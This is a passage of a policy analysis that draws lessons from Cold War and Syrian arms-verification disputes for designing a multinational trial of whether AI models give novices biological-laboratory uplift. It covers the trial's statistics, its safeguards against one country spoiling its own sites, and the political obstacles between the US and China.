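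In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But a failure to prove compliance is not evidence of cheating, even though a treaty may put the burden of proof on the accused. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered verification accurate to within a factor of 2 good enough, but their successors in the 1980s did not, even though the available methods had improved.

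### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace remote measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable. The speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. US officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it required foreign technicians at the test site.

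American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed to test their methods by having each side measure a nuclear explosion at the other's site. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that the United States had 34 technicians at Semipalatinsk by July 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

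CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. US officials insisted that the true yield was clearly below 150, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The officials were probably right. Given an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 is consistent with any yield from about 120 to 200 kilotons. But the United States had to explain away the same kind of reading it had held against the Soviet Union.

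Such readings are common when a country tests at the limit. If it explodes ten bombs of exactly 150 kilotons and its rival's estimates are accurate to within a factor of 2, there is about a 90% chance that at least one estimate will be above 200 kilotons. With a factor of 1.3, the chance is about 15%. The treaty's negotiators had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly. This allowance was for unexpected yields, and included no figure for how many high readings a rival should put down to measurement error.

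In February 1990 the US government stopped describing the violations as "likely", and it ratified the treaty that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment. Van der Vink and Paine think politics mattered more. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations feared ratification would lead to a complete test ban, and used the argument over measurement to delay ratification. In 1987 the White House did reject a proposal for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there.

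These explanations are compatible. The experiment gave both governments a respectable way to end the dispute, but both also had to want to end it. Relations had improved by then, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was far more willing to admit foreign scientists than its predecessors.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of using toxins as weapons, which the Soviet government denied. Refugees had described attacks that left yellow spots and made people ill. According to Fungi, a magazine about mushrooms and moulds, a US Army toxicologist thought the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds. The CIA secretly collected samples from an alleged attack site in Laos, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota found three of these toxins in amounts and mixtures not known in nature.

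Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues proposed that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The samples were full of pollen, which would be a poor way to spread a poison, and the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that the spotted leaves did not have significantly higher toxin levels than other plants in the region.

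Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert from Yale, then went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of droppings. It left about 200 spots per square metre in five minutes, according to *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, a 1984 newspaper report. A State Department official called the bee hypothesis "pure speculation" and said the government had much other evidence, The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* reported. The administration was still repeating its charge in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987) and does not appear to have withdrawn it since.

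The bee hypothesis explains the yellow spots well but not the illnesses, which Meselson attributed to ordinary diseases. His explanation is plausible, but no independent investigator examined the alleged sites and victims soon enough to rule out an attack. Some people still object that accepting the bee hypothesis means dismissing the refugees' testimony. Soviet scientists had no way to confirm where the CIA's samples came from or who had handled them.

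### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies believed that people had inhaled spores accidentally released from a military laboratory in the city, which would have suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Outsiders could not visit to investigate, and the two governments kept to their positions for more than a decade.

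The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The next year, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that same year. Most hospital records had been lost or were held by the KGB, so the researchers interviewed victims' families to work out where the victims had been.

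*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. A cloud of spores from the laboratory would produce this pattern, but contaminated meat, the Soviet explanation, would be very unlikely to. Meselson had previously favoured the Soviet explanation, so the findings went against his earlier view.

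The researchers reached this conclusion without entering the laboratory. Frontline, a US documentary series, reported that the site was still closed to Western inspectors years later. It also interviewed Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, who said workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

The president's admission did not completely end the dispute. Some Russian officials still blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

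### Chemical attacks in Syria

During Syria's civil war, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia, an ally of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, voted for it.

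The Mechanism then blamed Assad's government for some of the attacks. Russia rejected these findings and demanded major changes to how the investigators worked. On 24 October 2017, it vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate, two days before a report on an attack in Khan Sheikhoun was due. Russia had wanted to discuss that report before voting (Gulf Times, *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*). Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November. The next day, the Council voted 12 to 2 for a final 30-day extension (United Nations, 2017), but Russia vetoed that too, and the Mechanism closed that night.

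In June 2018, OPCW members got around the veto by voting at their conference, where no state has a veto, to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later, according to the OPCW (2026). The team requires "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions. This standard is weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but international inquiries commonly use it.

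In April 2020, the team's first report blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017 (Al-Bab, 2020). By January 2026, the team had blamed Assad's forces for six attacks in all, by the Syrian Network for Human Rights' count. The continuing investigation did not persuade Assad's government, which called a report blaming Syria for an attack on the town of Saraqib "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

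Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. A member of the team first entered the country in February 2025 (OPCW, 2026). In its next report, in January 2026, the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack in October 2016. According to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*, the OPCW said that the new authorities had given its investigators "full and unfettered access".

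In May 2026, with Syrian support, the OPCW found dozens of chemical munitions that the old government had never declared (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Even a cooperative government may be unable to account for everything. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

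### What helped, and what did not

| Dispute | Began | Access for outside investigators | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | 1976 | 1988, by agreement | Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990 |
| Yellow rain | 1981 | No open inspection of the alleged sites | Still disputed |
| Sverdlovsk | 1979 | 1992, to the city but not the laboratory | Strong evidence by 1994, though some officials still deny it |
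| Chlorine attack in Syria | 2016 | 2025, after Assad fell | Syria's new government cooperates |

Physical access helped investigators wherever they got it, but the accused government allowed it only after a change of leadership. A state that waits for a dispute before asking for access will probably be refused. A halt agreement would therefore have to grant access to trials and models before a dispute arises, when neither side knows which of them the results will hurt.

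Even an arrangement made in advance can fail if one party can end it. Russia initially supported the Joint Investigative Mechanism but closed it after it produced results. An inquiry can outlast such opposition if no single state controls its mandate, as the OPCW's team did, although Assad's government still ignored the team's findings.

Calibrating seismic estimates against one test of known yield at Semipalatinsk could reveal a bias that thousands of extra readings would have repeated. Uplift trials also have biases that more data would not remove, from sources such as poor user training or an unrealistic proxy task. If two governments ran the same tasks with the same public model and got different results, they would know that their methods differed before they argued about a dangerous model, though they would still have to find out which method was more accurate.

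Evidence that others could check also stayed credible longer than evidence from one government. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past nuclear tests. A Norwegian seismic station had recorded four of them, and its readings agreed with the published yields to within about 30%. At Sverdlovsk, the victims' locations matched the wind direction. The US case on yellow rain depended heavily on covert samples and undisclosed intelligence, which rivals had little reason to trust.

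The states did not agree on an error rate before any of these disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union might have avoided much of the argument if they had decided in 1974 how many high readings would count as a violation, and which correction to use until they could calibrate the sites. Those numbers would probably have been easier to agree on before either side had accused the other.

### Why an uplift dispute would be harder

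A nuclear test has one true yield, which the testing state can measure from the debris, so seismologists could check their method against known yields. An AI model has no single known uplift, because uplift depends on who uses the model, for what task and for how long. Two honest governments could calibrate their trials against each other and both be wrong about how much a model would help real attackers.

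Uplift estimates are also less precise than seismic ones. Active Site's confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is a factor of about 3.3 in either direction, compared with a factor of 2 for the seismic estimates. At the same success rates, a trial would need about 450 participants to match the seismic estimates and about 3,200 to match the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX. Seismologists also had hundreds of explosions to study and could record them from other countries without permission. A rival cannot measure uplift from abroad if the model is secret, and nobody will run hundreds of wet-lab trials.

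The accusations about Sverdlovsk and Syria concerned past events, and investigators used evidence from victims, weather records and leftover munitions to establish much of what had happened, years later. A halt would depend on a prediction about what people might do with a model that does not yet exist. If the halt prevented the predicted attacks, a government that had opposed it could still claim that they would never have happened. If developers kept training and an attack followed, investigators might still be unable to tell whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

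The nuclear limit also lasted through 14 years of argument partly because it restricted both countries so little. Both said throughout that they were observing it, even though neither had ratified it. Before it took effect, the United States had nearly two years to test new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield, and American officials assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. A country that believed its rival was ahead would have no such reassurance under a training halt, and the models in question could be obsolete before even a year-long dispute was settled.

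## Would a trial run jointly by several countries be more convincing?

A joint trial would probably be more convincing, because a government cannot easily dismiss a result as staged if its own staff helped produce it. Six sites the size of Active Site's would together also have about 92% power to detect a doubling of novices' success rate, compared with 28% for one site. But no group of countries appears to have run an uplift trial together. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most for a halt, have so far agreed on little more than talks and a way to warn each other about accidents.

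### What countries already test together

Government AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025 and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

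The network had published three joint testing exercises by mid-2025. The second measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). The third tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages, including Mandarin, of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. It also describes tests of how well agents solved cybersecurity problems. The United States is not on the list of participants.

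None of these exercises appears to have measured what people can do with a model. In the third exercise, people translated the tasks and graded the agents' behaviour. In a later joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, a model simulated the user.

The network has other priorities. Its December 2025 meeting concentrated on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American member. The network's first guidance document, finished in 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, elicitation and keeping logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance would help with the computer side of an uplift trial, but not with recruiting novices or running a laboratory.

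Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money. Its stated first tasks are detecting biological threats and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The lab would have suitable expertise for uplift trials, but the announced plans do not include them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

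The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Analysts had listed AI-designed biological weapons among the leaders' shared fears, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

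On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This seems to be the closest they have come to a joint trial. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might set up a way to report incidents, but did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation.

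The Shenzhen summit later that month did little to change this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reported that President Xi Jinping called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI. President Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A halt condition attached to a joint trial would be regulation, though the trial itself would not. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

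### How a joint trial could work

Suppose a trial has six sites: two in the United States, two in China and two in other countries that both governments accept. Each site recruits 77 novices for each of two arms, making 924 people across all sites, and every site uses the same harmless laboratory tasks.

The governments first agree on the protocol, the threshold and the decision rule, and each keeps a sealed copy. The protocol specifies the model version, the training course, the equipment and what the internet arm may use. Every site then runs a short pilot with an older public model to calibrate the sites against each other.

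A neutral statistician randomly assigns people at each site to the AI arm or the internet arm. Every site must have both arms, because if most of the AI arm worked in one country and most of the internet arm in the other, nobody could separate the model's effect from differences between the countries' volunteers and laboratories.

Each government sends observers to the other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment. The observers check that nobody in the internet arm is using AI, and interview participants in private about coaching or pressure to fail. They need the right to visit unannounced, since staff can follow the rules only when a visit is scheduled.

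The sites label participants' samples with codes, and a panel with one member from each rival country and one from a neutral country grades them without knowing which trial arm or site they came from. The organisers also add control samples of known content. If a laboratory misreads those, the panel can correct the fault before anyone matches the codes to arms and sites. This works well when an instrument counts cells or virus, but the language of a written plan would often reveal its country of origin.

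### What six sites add

Pooling the sites makes the trial much more informative, if they all have Active Site's base rate of 6.6% and the model helps equally at each:

| Sites | People per arm | Power to detect a doubling | Chance of ruling out a doubling if the model has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 28% | 21% |
| 4 | 308 | 79% | 63% |
| 6 | 462 | 92% | 80% |

Six sites could also finish in eight weeks work that would take one site 48 weeks. If each site cost as much as Active Site's whole trial, the total would be about $11.4 million.

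A joint trial also provides a check that a single large site cannot, because it collects new data in several places at once. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between rerunning an analysis on the same data and asking the same question with new data, and cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data. But each site in a joint trial is too small on its own to confirm or refute the others.

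The gain is smaller if the model's effect really differs between sites. The standard error of the average gain across $k$ sites is then:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + \tau^2}{k}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of one site's estimate, about 4.8 percentage points when the model doubles success, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across sites. If the average gain is 6.6 points and $\tau$ is 5 points, about two-thirds of sites have a true gain between 1.6 and 11.6 points. The trial's power then falls from 92% to 65%, or to a little under half if the analysts also account for the uncertainty in estimating $\tau$ from only six sites.

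Larger sites reduce $s$ but not $\tau$, so adding sites is better than enlarging them. Twelve sites of half the size would have 78% power with the same 924 people. The parties could ignore $\tau$ if they only wanted to know what happened at these six sites, but a halt condition concerns people who were never at any of them, so the analysis has to include it.

Nobody has measured $\tau$ for an uplift trial, but a joint test by Singapore and South Korea gives some idea of the problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two institutes gave the same scenarios to the same three models, using software that each had built separately. On Singapore's six scenarios, one model completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's version of the test, but only 35% in South Korea's. In the other five comparisons, which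 covered the other models and South Korea's scenarios, the results differed by less than five percentage points. The one large gap appeared even though the institutes were friendly and had agreed on scenarios and scoring criteria. However, they had deliberately left some differences between their systems, and rivals running an uplift trial would try to remove such differences.

Some differences between sites would be very hard to remove. China blocks YouTube, the resource that Active Site's participants found most useful. The organisers could give the Chinese sites special access, but the internet arm would then have more help than an ordinary person in China. Models may also give better advice in English than in Chinese. If only 1% of people at a site succeed without a model, the expected number of successes in its internet arm would be less than one, so the site would add very little to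 the result.

### When the sites disagree

Sites will often seem to disagree by chance, even when the trial is run properly. If the model doubles the success rate at every site, there is about a 40% chance that the AI arm does worse than the internet arm at one or more of the six sites. There is also about a 50% chance that the result is statistically significant in exactly one of the two rival countries. A government could easily present either outcome as proof that its rival had cheated.

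The parties should therefore base their decision on the pooled result, and judge disagreement by the size of the gap between countries, not by which country's result is statistically significant. They could, for example, open an inquiry if the gain at one country's sites differs from the average gain at the other four countries' sites by more than about eight points, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The pooled result should stand until the inquiry finds a specific fault, because otherwise a government could escape a halt by spoiling the work at its own sites.

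One country could still weaken the evidence by making sure that its two sites found no uplift. The trial's power to detect a doubling at the other sites would then fall from 92% to about 66%. The eight-point check would detect the interference less than half the time, so observers would have to catch many of the remaining cases. Without neutral sites, each rival would control three of the six, and the power would fall to about 45%. Neutral sites are therefore useful even if both governments trust their own laboratories more.

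### Why governments might refuse

Sharing the model is probably the largest obstacle. Even Britain recently lost access to unreleased US models, and China could expect much less access than Britain. The US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models until US authorities judged them secure, then restored British access in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

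The developer could keep the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on its own computers and let all six sites connect remotely. China would then have to trust that the developer wasn't giving Chinese participants worse answers. The US would worry about what the answers revealed. At Active Site's rate of use, the AI arms at the two Chinese sites would send about 130,000 prompts to a model without its usual safeguards. China could study the answers or use them to train its own model, and the White House has already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft.

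US restrictions could block the trial even if both leaders wanted it. NDTV Profit reports that earlier in 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The organisers would probably need an explicit exemption for the model, the computers and the foreign participants.

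Teaching a rival's citizens laboratory skills may matter less than it seems. Both countries already have many trained biologists, so a few hundred novices who can grow cells would not change what either state can do. Individuals could still misuse these skills, and records could leak from any of the six sites. The concern about helping a rival is much stronger for trials that test whether a model helps experts design new weapons, because a state could use those results directly.

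Any government could also block a trial by delaying it. If each site has an independent 80% chance of getting its approvals, equipment and model access on time, there is only a 26% chance that all six will be ready, but a 90% chance that at least four will be. Four sites would still provide 79% power, so the agreement could let the trial begin with four. It would also have to bind any country that held back its own sites, even though that country would not have helped produce the result.

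### Weaker forms of cooperation

Two countries could avoid sharing secret models by running parallel trials on one protocol, each testing its own model with its own volunteers. With three sites, each trial would have about 67% power to detect a doubling. But if the results differed, neither country could tell whether the models or the trials were the cause, and each would still have to trust the other's account. Exchanging observers would help with that trust.

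A third country could host one large trial instead. The developer would then have to give only one foreign government access, and neither rival would control the laboratory. Both rivals would have to accept the host. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Britain wants to be an "honest broker", but Britain depends on American companies for access to models, and China might reasonably object to that. China might find Singapore easier to accept, although Singapore too belongs to a network that includes the US and not China.

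A halt needs a clear decision, a timely result, few errors and acceptance by the states that lose from it. The forms of cooperation meet these demands to different degrees:

| Form | Clear decision | In time | Few errors | Accepted by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint trial | Yes, with a rule agreed in advance | Only with sites and approvals already in place | Yes, if the sites differ little | Most likely |
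| Parallel national trials | No, if the two results conflict | More likely, since neither country waits for the other | Less so, with half the people in each | Partly, with observers |
| Trial in a third country | Yes | Depends on access to the model | Yes, if it is as large as six sites | Only if both trust the host |
| Exchange of testing methods | No | Produces no trial result | No | Not applicable |

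The two countries could start with parallel trials of the same open-weight model, which both can already download. Neither would have to share a secret model, and because both would test the same one, they could pool their results and get most of the statistical gain of a full joint trial. They would also get their first measurement of $\tau$. A halt would most likely concern the strongest unreleased models, which these trials would not cover, so the countries would still need to agree on access to those.
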